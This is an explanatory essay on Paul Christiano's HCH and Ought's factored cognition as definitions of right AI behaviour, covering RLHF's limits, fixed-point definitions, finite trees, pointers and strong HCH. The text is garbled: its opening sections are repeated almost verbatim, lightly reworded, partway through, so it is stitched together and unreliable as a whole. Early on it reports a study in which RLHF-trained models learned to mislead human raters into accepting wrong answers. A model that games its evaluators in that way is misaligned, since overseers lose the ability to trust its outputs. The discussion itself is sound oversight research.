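# Factored cognition and HCH as definitions of what an overseer would endorse

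## What does it mean to define right AI behaviour by what a tree of humans would conclude?

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a proposed definition of the right answer to a question. A human receives the question and can ask copies of themselves smaller questions, and those copies can consult further copies in turn. The right answer is whatever the first human concludes. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), mainly intended the definition for questions about what an AI system should do. Under this definition, the system acts rightly when it does what the tree of humans would tell it to do.

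Defining right AI behaviour by what a tree of humans would conclude is roundabout. The direct way is to show people what the system did and ask whether they approve. The case for the tree starts from the cases where this fails.

### Outputs that no rater can judge

Developers already train AI systems on human approval, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, and their preferences are used to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what people will prefer. The system then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) traces the method to the observation that people can often recognise a good answer to a complex request, even though nobody can write down a formula for one.

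Human raters sometimes misjudge answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports an experiment in which people judged a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and their judgments were checked against known correct answers. After training, their false positive rate, the rate at which they accepted wrong answers, rose by 24% on a reading-comprehension test and by 18% on programming problems. The training followed standard practice, with no rewards designed to produce this effect, and the model got better at making its answers look right. Raters can also reject good answers. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that people who cannot follow a correct and insightful answer may score it very poorly.

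The reading and programming tests came with an answer key, so "right" meant something apart from what the raters thought, and the researchers could measure how far off the raters were. Christiano has used an example with no answer key, in which an AI system proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an inscrutable argument about physics. The overseer (the person or group whose approval is meant to set the standard) can't judge the design, so they can either approve it and see what happens or reject whatever they don't understand, which means losing every good design that is hard to follow.

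A computer can mark a sum or run a program against tests, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) credits rule-based rewards of this kind with real successes. Automatic checks work less well for open-ended tasks, where several responses may be valid under standards that shift with the context. Giving the rater an AI assistant helps somewhat, but this approach is still limited by the gap in ability between rater and system that it is meant to close. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier work that compared oversight methods across four games and found that every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

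Treating all of this as a measurement problem, to be solved with better-equipped raters, requires saying what the raters should measure. If "right" just means "what raters approve", then a model that learns to fool raters has learned to behave rightly, and the 2024 experiment found nothing wrong. Anyone who thinks it did find something wrong is relying on some other standard, which nobody has yet stated for the accelerator.

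### One person with all the time they need

A natural repair is to idealise the rater. Google DeepMind (2025) says its oversight research aims to tell whether an AI's answers are good or bad, which leaves "good" undefined. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) defines it by the judgement of a hypothetical person who has understood all the reasons behind the system's output and has unlimited ability to reflect on them. We can call this person a single reflective judge, someone who considers a question for as long as needed, with all the help they want, and then gives a verdict. Right behaviour would then be whatever the judge would endorse, meaning approve given adequate thought and information.

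As a description of what people want, this is hard to dispute, but it is also hard to state precisely enough for a machine to aim at. A precise definition has to specify how long the judge gets to think. A week is too short to learn the physics behind the accelerator. Ten thousand years might be enough, but no human has ever thought for that long, so it's not clear what "a human thinking for ten thousand years" refers to. And if the verdict at year 900 differs from the verdict at year 1,000, we need some reason to base the definition on one rather than the other.

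It is just as unclear what help the judge should have. A judge who relies on physicists will repeat their mistakes, and if the judge can consult the AI system under review, that system helps set the standard it is judged by.

Spending decades on one question would also change the judge, perhaps making them wiser, perhaps obsessed or just worn down. If the person who started would be appalled by the person who finished, it isn't obvious whose endorsement should count. Nothing in the definition guarantees that long reflection will improve a person's beliefs while keeping their values intact, though people tend to assume it will.

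### A tree of short-lived copies

The second candidate still relies on a person, but doesn't give them a long life. The best-known illustration is a thought experiment in *Factored Cognition*, by Ought, a non-profit that studied how machine learning could support deliberation. Readers imagine all the questions they could answer in 15 minutes with a computer. They can look things up, do calculations and weigh considerations. But if they are new to that part of physics, they probably can't say what a field theory with spontaneously broken supersymmetry looks like, because they don't have time to learn it.

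Now suppose that during those 15 minutes the reader can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy is as capable and motivated as the original and also has 15 minutes of subjective time, but runs so fast that its answer comes back at once. With one layer of copies, 101 people each think for 15 minutes, or about 25 hours in total. If each copy can also delegate to 100 copies, the total rises to 1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101 people and about 2,525 hours, more than a year of full-time work, while the person at the top still spends only 15 minutes.

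These totals are upper limits. Somebody who used all 100 copies would have nine seconds per copy to write the question and read the answer, with no time left to think. More importantly, 2,525 hours of thought spread over 10,101 people differs from 2,525 hours of thought by one person, because every copy starts from scratch and nobody develops a feel for the subject.

Christiano and a reader disagreed about how much that matters in the comments on his original proposal, *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018). The reader asked what a tree could do with ten levels, ten queries per person and a day for each person to think, which comes to about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years. Christiano guessed that such a tree could roughly get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, provided the copies could pass around labels for material too large to read. He added that it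 was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. If a single person has to have that fluency, adding more people may not produce it.

Ought calls this style of work factored cognition, which means splitting a piece of learning or reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. The case for defining right AI behaviour by the tree's conclusions depends on a bet that hard thinking can be done this way.

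The tree has some advantages over a single reflective judge. Its time limit is explicit. The help comes only from copies of the same person and whatever tools the definition allows, so no outside adviser influences the standard unnoticed. No copy lives long enough to become a different person. But the tree also depends on which person is copied, how many minutes each copy gets, and how many layers there are, and changing any of these could give a different verdict.

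### From considered judgment to HCH

Christiano had been looking for a precise standard of this sort for some years before HCH. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "indirect normativity", which means giving a machine its goal by describing a process that would work out what the goal should be. He claimed that the result was the first precise specification of a goal that was "not terrible", in the sense that a machine could pursue it without restrictions and without obviously terrible consequences, but he didn't think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

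The direct ancestor of HCH is a later post, *Implementing our considered judgment*. Christiano notes that the answer to a complicated question depends on the answers to many related ones. For example, how long a flight takes depends on the weather and the crew's competence, which in turn depends on each member. It would help to have the right answers to those questions first, so he imagines spending a few days on a question Q with all the normal tools and an oracle that answers any other question Q′ with his own considered judgment about Q′. That judgment is whatever he would have written down at the end of the same process, had he started from Q′.

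The definition is circular, and Christiano deals with the circle mathematically. Let J be a function that takes any question and returns an answer. Let R[J] be the function that returns what the person would answer after a few days' work with J available to consult. Since the person can call J as often as they like, R[J] should be at least as good as J. If the two coincide, so that

J = R[J],

then further reflection changes nothing, and J reflects the person's considered judgment. Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a standard result about continuous functions, guarantees that at least one such J exists, provided that J may answer at random.

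Chess shows how a circle like this can produce correct answers. To decide whether White wins from some position, the person considers each of White's possible moves and asks J whether White wins from the resulting position. If the position is already checkmate, the person reports the result. If J is right about every later position, R[J] is right about this one, so by induction the person's considered judgment about chess can be perfect, even if the person is a mediocre player. The induction needs extra care when games can loop. Christiano conceded that most questions don't break up so neatly, but thought that being able to consider every intermediate question would be very powerful for messy ones too.

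A fixed point can exist and still be bad, and Christiano raised two worries about this. One was that some answer V might be so persuasive or disruptive that anyone who reads it writes V as their own answer, whatever the question was. A function that always returns V would then satisfy the equation. Christiano thought such an extreme case was unlikely, and hoped that enough scrutiny of each step would catch milder ones.

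The other worry is that the person may not be competent enough for deliberation to help. A four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would be no better than the child's first reaction, and the same might be true of an adult. His answer was that an adult knows to ask "How should I approach this question?" and has days to use the answer. There may be a threshold of competence past which consulting oneself keeps improving one's judgment, and adults may be past it. He thought there was a "good chance" of this, and I would not be much more confident than that.

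## What does it mean to define right AI behaviour by what a tree of humans would conclude?

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a proposed definition of the right answer to a question. A human receives the question and can ask smaller questions of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. The right answer is whatever the first human concludes with all that help. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), mainly had in mind questions about what an AI system should do. Under this proposal, the system acts rightly when it does what the tree of humans would tell it to do.

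Defining right AI behaviour by what a tree of humans would conclude is indirect. It would be more direct to show people what the system did and ask whether they approve. The case for the tree starts from the situations where asking people fails.

### Outputs that no rater can judge

Developers already train AI systems on human approval, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, and developers use their preferences to train a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer. The system then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) traces the method to the observation that it is extremely hard to write a formula for good performance on a complex task, but people can often recognise a good output when they see one.

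*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports an experiment in which people judged a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and their judgments were checked against known correct answers. After training, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on a reading-comprehension test and by 18% on programming problems. The training followed standard practice, and the rewards were not designed to produce this effect, but the model got better at appearing correct. Raters can also err in the other direction. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that people who cannot follow a correct and insightful answer may score it very poorly.

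The reading and programming tests had an answer key, so "right" meant something apart from what the raters thought, and the researchers could measure how far off the raters were. There is no answer key in Christiano's example of an AI system that wants to build a particle accelerator a certain way and defends the design with an inscrutable argument about physics. The overseer (the person or group whose approval sets the standard) can approve the design and see what happens, or can refuse whatever they don't understand and lose every good design that is hard to follow, but neither option involves judging the design itself.

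Automatic checks are of limited use here. A computer can mark a sum or run a program against tests, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) credits such rule-based rewards with real successes, but an open-ended task may have several valid responses under standards that shift with the context. Giving the rater an AI assistant helps somewhat, but the same gap in ability limits this approach too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier work that compared oversight methods across four games and found that every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

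Before we can treat this as a measurement problem that better-equipped raters would solve, we need to say what they should be measuring. If "right" just means "what raters approve", then a model that learns to fool raters has learned to behave rightly, and the 2024 experiment found nothing wrong. Anyone who thinks it did find something wrong is relying on some other standard, which nobody has yet specified for the accelerator.

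### One person with all the time they need

A natural repair is to idealise the rater. Google DeepMind (2025) says its oversight research aims to tell whether an AI's answers are good or bad, but does not define "good". Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, define it by the judgement of a hypothetical person who has understood all the reasons behind the system's output and has unlimited ability to reflect on them. We can call such a person a single reflective judge, someone who considers a question for as long as needed, with all the help they want, and then gives a verdict. The judge's endorsement, meaning considered approval given adequate thought and information, would then define right behaviour.

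This is a reasonable description of what people want, but it is hard to state precisely enough for a machine to use as a target. The definition has to specify how long the judge gets to think. A week is too short to learn the physics behind the accelerator. Ten thousand years might be enough, but no human has ever thought for that long, so it's not clear what "a human thinking for ten thousand years" refers to. And if the verdict at year 900 differs from the verdict at year 1,000, the definition needs some reason to prefer one of them.

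It is just as unclear what help the judge should have. A judge who can consult physicists will adopt their mistakes, and if the judge can consult the AI system under review, that system helps set the standard it is judged by.

A judge who spends decades on one question becomes a different person, perhaps wiser, perhaps obsessed or worn down. If the person who started would be appalled by the person who finished, it isn't obvious whose endorsement should count. Nothing in the definition guarantees that long reflection improves a person's beliefs and leaves their values intact.

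### A tree of short-lived copies

The second candidate still relies on a person, but without the long life. In a thought experiment in *Factored Cognition*, Ought, a non-profit that studied how machine learning could support deliberation, asks the reader to think of all the questions they could answer in 15 minutes with a computer. They can look things up, do calculations and weigh considerations. If they have never studied field theories with spontaneously broken supersymmetry, they probably can't say what one looks like, because they don't have time to learn that part of physics.

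Suppose that during those 15 minutes the reader can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy is as capable and motivated as the reader and also has 15 minutes of subjective time, but runs so fast that it answers immediately. With one layer of copies, 101 people each think for 15 minutes, or about 25 hours in total. If each of those copies can delegate to 100 more, the total rises to 10,101 people (1 + 100 + 10,000) and about 2,525 hours, more than a year of full-time work, while the reader still spends only 15 minutes.

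These totals are upper limits. Someone who used all 100 copies would have nine seconds per copy to write the question and read the answer, with no time left to think. More importantly, 2,525 hours of thought spread over 10,101 people differs from one person thinking for 2,525 hours, because every copy starts from scratch and nobody develops an intuition for the subject.

The comments on Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* discuss how much this matters. A reader asked what a tree could do with ten levels, ten queries per person and a day for each person to think, which comes to about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million person-years. Christiano guessed that such a tree could roughly get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least if the copies could use pointers (labels for passing on material without reading it). He added that it was hard to know and that most people were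 less optimistic (paulfchristiano, 2018). The reader replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. Adding more people to the tree may not help if a single person has to have that fluency.

Ought calls this style of work factored cognition, which means splitting a piece of learning or reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. The tree is a serious candidate for defining right AI behaviour only if hard thinking can still be done when it is split up this way.

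The tree has some advantages over a single reflective judge. Its time limit is explicit. Each copy gets help only from other copies of the same person and whatever tools the definition allows, so no outside adviser can influence the standard unnoticed. No copy exists long enough to become a different person. But the tree also requires choices about which person to copy, how many minutes each copy gets, and how many layers to include, and different choices could lead to different verdicts.

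### From considered judgment to HCH

Christiano had been looking for a precise standard of this sort for some years before HCH. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "indirect normativity", which means giving a machine its goal by describing a process that would work out what the goal should be. Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, nobody had previously specified a goal that was both precise and "not terrible", meaning that a machine could pursue it without restrictions and without obviously terrible consequences. He didn't think the result was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

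The direct ancestor of HCH is another of Christiano's posts, *Implementing our considered judgment*. He starts from the observation that the answer to a complicated question depends on the answers to many related ones. How long a flight takes depends on the weather and the crew's competence, the crew's competence depends on each member, and so on. Ideally he would have the right answers to all of those first, so he imagines spending a few days on a question Q with all the normal tools plus an oracle that answers any other question Q′ with his own considered judgment about Q′. His considered judgment about Q′ is whatever he would have written down at the end of the same process, had he started from Q′.

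The definition is circular, and Christiano handles the circle mathematically. Let J be a function that takes any question and returns an answer. Let R[J] be the function that returns what the person would answer after a few days' work with J available to consult. Since the person can call J as often as they like, R[J] should be at least as good as J. If the two coincide, so that

J = R[J],

then further reflection changes nothing, and J reflects the person's considered judgment. Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a standard result about continuous functions, guarantees that at least one such J exists, provided that J may answer at random.

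A circle like this can produce correct answers in chess, for example. To decide whether White wins from some position, the person goes through White's possible moves and asks J whether White wins after each one. If the position is checkmate, the person reports the result. If J is right about every later position, R[J] is right about this one, so by induction the person's considered judgment about chess can be perfect, even if the person is a mediocre player. Games that loop need extra care. Christiano conceded that most questions don't break up so neatly, but thought that being able to consider every intermediate question would be very powerful for those too.

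The equation can have a bad fixed point. Suppose some answer V is so disruptive that anyone who reads it writes V as their own answer, whatever the question was. A function that always returns V then satisfies the equation. Christiano, who raised this case, thought anything so extreme was unlikely and hoped that enough scrutiny of each step would catch milder versions.

He also worried that an adult's considered judgment might be no better than their first reaction, as is probably true of a four-year-old thinking about political economy. He answered that an adult knows to ask "How should I approach this question?" and has days to use the reply. There may be a threshold of competence past which consulting oneself keeps improving one's judgment, and adults may be past it. He said only that there was "a good chance" of this, and much of the proposal depends on it.

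Unlike the single reflective judge, this definition came with a sketch of how a machine could learn it. Christiano assumed a very strong prediction algorithm. For 99% of questions, the algorithm predicts what the person would say. For the other 1%, the person spends the few days working out an answer, consulting the algorithm on related questions, and the algorithm learns from the result. If its predictions are perfect, the algorithm is the J in the equation. It still can't give the exact weight of Mars unless the person could find that out, but Christiano doubted that this was a drawback, because when a machine asks what it should do, "an experiment" can be the right answer.

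The name HCH dates from 29 January 2016. Christiano's HCH post reduces the set-up to a human called Hugh and a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if Hugh had the machine. He called it "our best way to precisely specify" a human's enlightened judgment, but immediately added that it had plenty of problems. In a wiki version of *Humans Consulting HCH*, the caveat reads "a pretty problematic model".

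Ought presented early work on its project in May 2018. A report on experiments with human participants followed in January 2020, and software for composing calls to language models in September 2022. Ought had a practical motive as well as a philosophical one. Training a machine on thinking requires a record of thinking, and the only concrete way Ought knew to get one was to have people deliberate in small, explicit steps. Iterated amplification, Christiano's method for training AI models to approximate the tree, needs the same kind of record.

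### Three ways to read HCH

People discussing HCH often talk past each other because the acronym is used for philosophical questions, experiments and training methods. Adam Shimi's *Epistemology of HCH* distinguishes three readings and rejects a fourth, that HCH is a scientific explanation of enlightened judgment. Shimi argues that it can't be one because nobody has observed enlightened judgments to check it against.

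People have intuitions about enlightened judgment, for instance that it should draw on many perspectives and shouldn't change without new information. On the first reading, HCH is a philosophical abstraction meant to capture those intuitions in a form useful for aligning a system that answers questions. We can test it by looking for cases where HCH's output conflicts with those intuitions. In a case Shimi adapts from Joe Collman, the human in the tree is a committed altruist, who might ignore the question and send back something more valuable, such as a cure for a cancer. The cure would be good to have, but it would not be an enlightened answer to the question.

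The second reading treats HCH as an intermediary alignment scheme, halfway between an ideal and a design. Shimi contrasts it with coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal that defines what someone truly wants as what they would want if they had all the facts, time to consider every option, and enough self-knowledge to catch their own biases. That proposal defines a goal but doesn't explain how to build a system that meets it, whereas HCH has a structure that engineers can try to approximate. People who read HCH this way assume that the tree's answers are the ones they want, and ask how closely a real system could match them and what resources that would take.

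On the third reading, HCH is a model of computation, like a Turing machine. The theorist replaces the human with something that has exact mathematical properties and proves what the tree can and cannot compute. This is difficult because Christiano's arguments describe the human with words like "cooperative" and "reasonable", which may be as hard to formalise as good judgment itself.

This section is about the first reading, HCH as a standard of correctness. Shimi places Ought's experiments under the second reading and warns against judging them by what they show about whether HCH is aligned. That is fair to the experiments, but the two readings are more closely connected than this warning suggests. A standard has to give sensible verdicts in the cases people need it for. If a tree of people with fifteen minutes each can't make sense of the accelerator design, its conclusion doesn't define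 the right decision about the accelerator, however faithful the copies are. So the evidence on what such trees can do and the theorems on what they could do in principle both bear on whether HCH defines anything worth aiming at.

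## How is HCH defined, and what do its variants change?

Let H(Q, M) stand for the answer that Hugh, the human in Christiano's definition, gives to a question Q when he can consult a machine M. HCH is then a machine that satisfies

HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH)

for every question Q. As in J = R[J], the equation for considered judgment, the thing we want to define appears on both sides. Unrolling the equation gives an infinite tree. Each copy of Hugh is a node, with one question, a limited time to work, and the answers to whatever subquestions it asked.

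### Which human, and how much time

In a comment on Christiano's HCH post, Rafael Harth points out that HCH is a family of schemes with two parameters, the human h and the time t that each copy has to think.

The choice of h determines working habits as well as knowledge. Two people who know the same physics may differ in how readily they split a question and how carefully they check the answers to its parts. Instructions can remove some of this variation. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, which reviews ways to combine many short pieces of human work, includes a rule for every copy: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you."

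The time t limits how much information can pass between nodes, because a copy has to read the question, think, and write an answer within that time. *Implementing our considered judgment* gives the person a few days and allows a question to be a file of up to one gigabyte. Nobody could read that much text in a few days, but they could write a program to search it. A copy with 15 minutes can read at most a few pages and still have time to think.

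In the definition, the time Hugh spends waiting for answers doesn't count toward his limit. Harth describes this as freezing time for the human until the subtree has finished. Otherwise, the whole tree would have to finish within the first person's 15 minutes, and delegating would help very little.

A real person can't be paused while their subquestions are answered, so Ought considered three substitutes. The easiest is to stop the timer while the person waits, but people keep thinking, which breaks the time limit. The person could instead write a simple program in advance to combine the answers, but then they can't rethink after seeing them. Ought preferred to bring in a new worker after every subquestion. The first worker works until the first subquestion, and the next reads the page and continues. Anything the first worker didn't write down is lost. In a practical version, then, "a copy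 of Hugh" is a series of people working on the same page of notes rather than one person thinking for 15 minutes.

### A finite tree

An infinite tree is no help to someone who wants to know how much work a question needs. Ought wanted a guarantee that, for any task and any achievable quality of solution, some finite amount of computation is enough. That requires a definition for finite trees. Let x be a task, let H be a person with 15 minutes, and let f(x, n) be a procedure that solves x with at most n calls to H. In the recursive version,

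f(x, n) = H(x, H with limit n),

so a person works on x and can call on others, who can call on others in turn, up to n calls in total. Removing the limit gives HCH.

Ought's example is the question "What is 351 × 5019?" Suppose Hugh can multiply by a single digit or a round number but can't do anything harder in one sitting. He could split 351 into 300 and 51. The copies could then continue as follows.

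| Question the node sees | Subquestions it asks | How it gets its answer |
|---|---|---|
| 351 × 5019 | 300 × 5019 and 51 × 5019 | 1,505,700 + 255,969 = 1,761,669 |
| 300 × 5019 | 3 × 5019 | 15,057 × 100 = 1,505,700 |
| 51 × 5019 | 50 × 5019 | 250,950 + 5,019 = 255,969 |
| 3 × 5019 | none | 15,057 |
| 50 × 5019 | none | 250,950 |

The node that works out 3 × 5019 isn't told about 351 and doesn't need to be. The first node receives two numbers without the working behind them. Suppose the node responsible for 300 × 5019 drops a zero and returns 150,570. The first node then adds correctly and gets 406,539. A careful Hugh might notice that the answer should be close to 350 × 5,000, or 1,750,000, and ask again, but a careless Hugh would return the wrong total.

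The scheme is demanding for the people in it. Ought notes that a mistake by the person at the top makes the overall answer wrong, and that mistakes further down spread unless the people who use the affected answers are careful. A person can reduce their responsibility by doing very little and delegating the rest, but they still have to divide the work well and make clear how far others can rely on their answer.

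To limit the total number of calls, each node has a budget and decides how much of it each subquestion may use. Suppose the first node above starts with ten calls and allows up to four for 300 × 5019, including the call that asks this subquestion. The node that answers it makes one further call, so the branch uses two of its four calls and the first node has eight left. The other branch also uses two, which leaves six. It is easy to see how much each part of a sum needs, but for a question like whether to build the accelerator, the first node has to guess how hard each part is before anyone has worked on it. In Christiano's implementation, a node that runs out of budget must reply at once, but the reply can be an error message that explains the problem and requests more.

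### When the questions run out

Another commenter on the HCH post, Richard Kennaway, asked how the recursion ends. If Hugh responds to a question by putting it to the machine, the simulated Hugh must do the same, and so must every Hugh below him. If Hugh doesn't consult the machine, it goes unused.

The commenter Vaniver replied that this depends on Hugh's strategy. If Hugh passes the question on unchanged, he does build an infinite tower in which nobody does any work, but he can instead answer what he can and split only the questions that are too complicated. Given a mathematical conjecture, he might decide that he could prove it with lemmas A, B and C, and ask for each separately. The copy working on A might want smaller lemmas, and a copy further down might see an immediate proof of one of them. Copies can also report that they made no progress. Hugh can send along the list of questions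 already open above, to avoid circular chains in which A depends on B, B on C, and C on A.

Kennaway then stated the condition more exactly, saying that Hugh should only ask questions that are "smaller" than his own in some well-ordered sense, meaning that nothing can keep getting smaller forever. In the multiplication example, the first factor can measure size. It goes from 351 to 300 to 3 on one branch and from 351 to 51 to 50 on the other. Positive whole numbers can't keep falling forever, so every branch ends. Because each copy also has time for only finitely many subquestions, the whole tree is finite.

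A finite tree gives exactly one answer, provided that Hugh's answer depends only on his question and the replies he gets. The nodes at the bottom have no subquestions, so their answers are fixed, which fixes the answers one level up, and so on to the top. Kennaway wasn't impressed, because he thought the tree would only give the answer Hugh would have reached alone, but faster. That seems right for multiplication, but speed is most of what Hugh needs for a question that would take him a thousand years.

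If the questions don't shrink, the equation may no longer define a single machine. Suppose Hugh passes every question on unchanged and repeats whatever he hears. The equation becomes HCH(Q) = HCH(Q), which every machine satisfies. Or suppose he puts the same yes-or-no question to a copy and then says the opposite. Then neither "yes" nor "no" satisfies the equation. If the machine may answer at random and says "yes" with probability p, Hugh says "yes" with probability 1 − p, so the only solution is p = 1/2. The fixed-point theorem guarantees a solution of this sort, but answering at random doesn't express a considered judgment.

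A budget would prevent both failures by giving every node a definite answer. A node with no calls left has to answer alone, so no answer can depend on itself. But the answer can then depend on the size of the budget. If the contrary Hugh would say "yes" unaided, he says "no" with one layer of copies below him, "yes" with two, and keeps alternating however many layers are added.

A commenter called cousin_it described worse fixed points. HCH could return a "universal answer" that brainwashes every reader into repeating it, like the answer V in Christiano's earlier post. It could also be irrationally convinced of something, such as that God exists but nobody can communicate the proof. Christiano agreed that HCH isn't uniquely defined, even for a specified human, if the questions aren't well-founded (that is, if they can go on forever). He added that ruling out a bad solution would take work,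 and that he wouldn't count on a method "magically finding the answer".

This is a real concession, because HCH's main advantage was that it is easy to specify precisely. The universal answer is less of a worry in a finite tree, since some node has to come up with it first. But a machine that learns to satisfy the equation needn't build its answers from the bottom up, and could settle on whichever solution its training reaches. The definition of HCH therefore needs either a rule that makes the questions smaller at each step or a separate reason to prefer one solution.

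### Passing on more than a person can read

Recursion is only one way to get beyond 15 minutes. Ought also describes iteration, in which people work on the same task one after another. With three calls,

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init"))).

We read this from the inside out. The first person gets the task, the number of calls remaining, which is two, and a blank starting note. They write a partial answer, the second person improves it, and the third finishes it. Handing over notes this way allows any number of steps of thinking, sketching and revising, as long as each person can read the notes they inherit and write new ones in time. Recursion can imitate this process, because a node can put its progress into a subquestion and ask a copy to continue. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes the simple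 tree as an attempt to capture what a person would think after arbitrarily long reflection, and gives this kind of handover as an example.

Neither method can sort a list of a million items, because the list won't fit in a message that someone can read in 15 minutes. Ought addresses this with pointers, which are labels that stand for data. To find 300 × 5019, Hugh can put each number behind a label and ask the next copy to multiply #1 by #2. That copy can open a label to see the number, or pass it unopened to another copy. A book can be a chain of pointers, where each piece of text comes with a label for the next. A copy of Hugh asked to summarise the book opens only the first few sentences and delegates the rest.

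The data behind a pointer never changes. A node that wants a sorted list gets a pointer to a new list, and the old pointer still leads to the old one. Ought's reason is that if a node could alter data used in distant parts of the tree, it would affect nodes whose purposes it doesn't know. The instruction "return what is most helpful to whoever asked you" would then no longer be enough to guide its behavior.

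Pointers also matter in theory. Evan Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, treats the human as a program that can do only modest work per question, and assumes a perfectly trained model. His follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, shows that if messages are ordinary text, the tree can solve any problem a computer can solve in exponential time. With pointers, the tree can solve any problem a computer can solve at all. The proof of this stronger result counts down the steps until the computer halts, so it also relies on a recursion that ends.

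### Copies that remember

In the original definition, each copy answers once and can't be asked a follow-up. Ought's next addition lets nodes hold a conversation. When Hugh creates a copy, he gets a pointer to it, say @1. When he sends @1 a message, he gets a reply and a second pointer, @2, which stands for the same copy after the exchange. He can continue the conversation with @2, or return to @1 and ask something else as though the first exchange had never happened. He can also include @2 in a message to another copy, who can question @2 directly.

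A tree with these features is called strong HCH, and *Epistemology of HCH* notes that the original version is now called weak HCH. Definitions of strong HCH vary, though. Hubinger's post defines it as HCH in which messages can contain pointers to text of any length, while Zhu describes it as copies that talk to each other directly and share an external memory. Zhu also warns that most people use plain "HCH" for the weak version, whereas Christiano by then used it for the strong one. People who disagree about what "HCH" could do may therefore be talking about different trees.

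Strong HCH is more attractive for tasks that need a lot of accumulated knowledge. Zhu thinks that designing a rocket would be difficult for the weak HCH of someone who knows no calculus. In strong HCH, the knowledge could build up in the shared memory, while the humans act as workers for a larger system, like ants in a colony. Zhu admits some confusion about the details.

Memory also weakens the reason for having a tree. Harth worries that if Hugh can keep going back to the same copy, he doesn't need to split the question. He can ask one copy to start on the problem and then keep telling it to continue. If each message gives the copy another 15 minutes, a thousand messages give it 250 hours to think. The tree is then reduced to one agent overseeing another that thinks for much longer. Harth allows that this might still work, but it would no longer depend on factored cognition.

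We could tell Hugh not to do this. Harth replies that every restriction on follow-up messages then gives up some capability for security, so strong HCH isn't simply an improvement on weak HCH. I think he is right. A copy that has thought for 250 hours is on its way to becoming a different person, which short-lived copies were meant to prevent.

The worry has less force in the version that real people could carry out. Nobody can save a person's state of mind and restart it later, so Ought would have a different worker answer each message, using the written record of the conversation. Only that record carries over from one message to the next. This protects against a copy that slowly changes its values in private, but it also loses the private understanding that made a persistent copy useful.

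### Editing, inspecting and replacing nodes

The remaining additions in Ought's taxonomy deal mainly with mistakes. So far a node can only add to its page. If it can also edit or delete, a worker can replace a bad subquestion or an outdated result instead of leaving it to confuse the next worker. But a new worker who sees only the latest version doesn't know why a line disappeared, unlike someone who has watched the page develop. Ought suggests that we might give each person 15 minutes to make a single change, instead of having one person take several actions in that time.

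Even with editing, a node's work normally ends when it sends its answer. Ought therefore considers keeping every page open. The process starts from an empty answer, and people return to each page repeatedly to make small improvements. When an answer changes, the page that used it becomes "stale" and someone has to review it. In the multiplication example, if a worker restored the missing zero in 1,505,700, the first page would come up for revision.

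This matters more as the tree grows, because if one call in a hundred goes wrong, a tree with 10,101 nodes will contain about a hundred mistakes. Revisiting pages gives people a chance to find them, but Ought leaves open how revision relates to reliability. No node has access to the whole tree, so an algorithm has to choose which page to work on next. Cycling through all the pages may be enough if we only care about eventually getting a good answer, but it could waste a lot of work.

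Reflection is for failures that don't show up on any single page, where every node acts sensibly on what it sees but the computation as a whole goes wrong. With reflection, a node can turn the entire tree of pages into a data structure, put it behind a pointer, and ask copies to examine it. If the structure includes the nodes above, a copy that doesn't know which unit to use can look up what the answer is for. This helps, but the copy is then no longer working on a subtask it could do well without knowing the larger purpose.

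Ought acknowledges a bootstrapping problem here. Reasoning about an enormous computation in small pieces is itself hard to split up. If the tree can't yet handle such tasks, it may not be able to use reflection to find out why.

Meta-execution changes how a node decides what to do. Ordinarily, a person reads the question and chooses an action. In meta-execution, a second tree works out what an agent in this situation should do next, with the situation hidden behind pointers. If the original question begins with "Read this book", one person might learn only that the first word starts with the letter R. Humans still do all the work at the bottom of the tree, but each person contributes only one small step towards choosing the action.

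Every decision now takes a tree of its own, which adds work. Later nodes can reuse some of that work, because a decision that someone makes without opening a pointer applies to every value the pointer might have. Splitting up a question may also make it harmless when reading it in full would make a person malfunction. But someone who sees only fragments loses whatever they would have understood from the question as a whole.

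### Versions a machine could run

These trees and the equation HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH) are all ideals. Christiano also defined three versions that people could implement. Each keeps the circular definition but replaces the perfect copies with an existing method.

HCHᴾ is what a prediction algorithm P predicts a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. Max-HCHᴬ uses a reinforcement learning algorithm A, and the human evaluates an answer instead of writing one. Max-HCHᴬ is A's output when its objective is to maximise the evaluation given by a human who can consult max-HCHᴬ. In the third version, participants in a market predict what a human will say, and the human can first consult the market's predictions about other questions.

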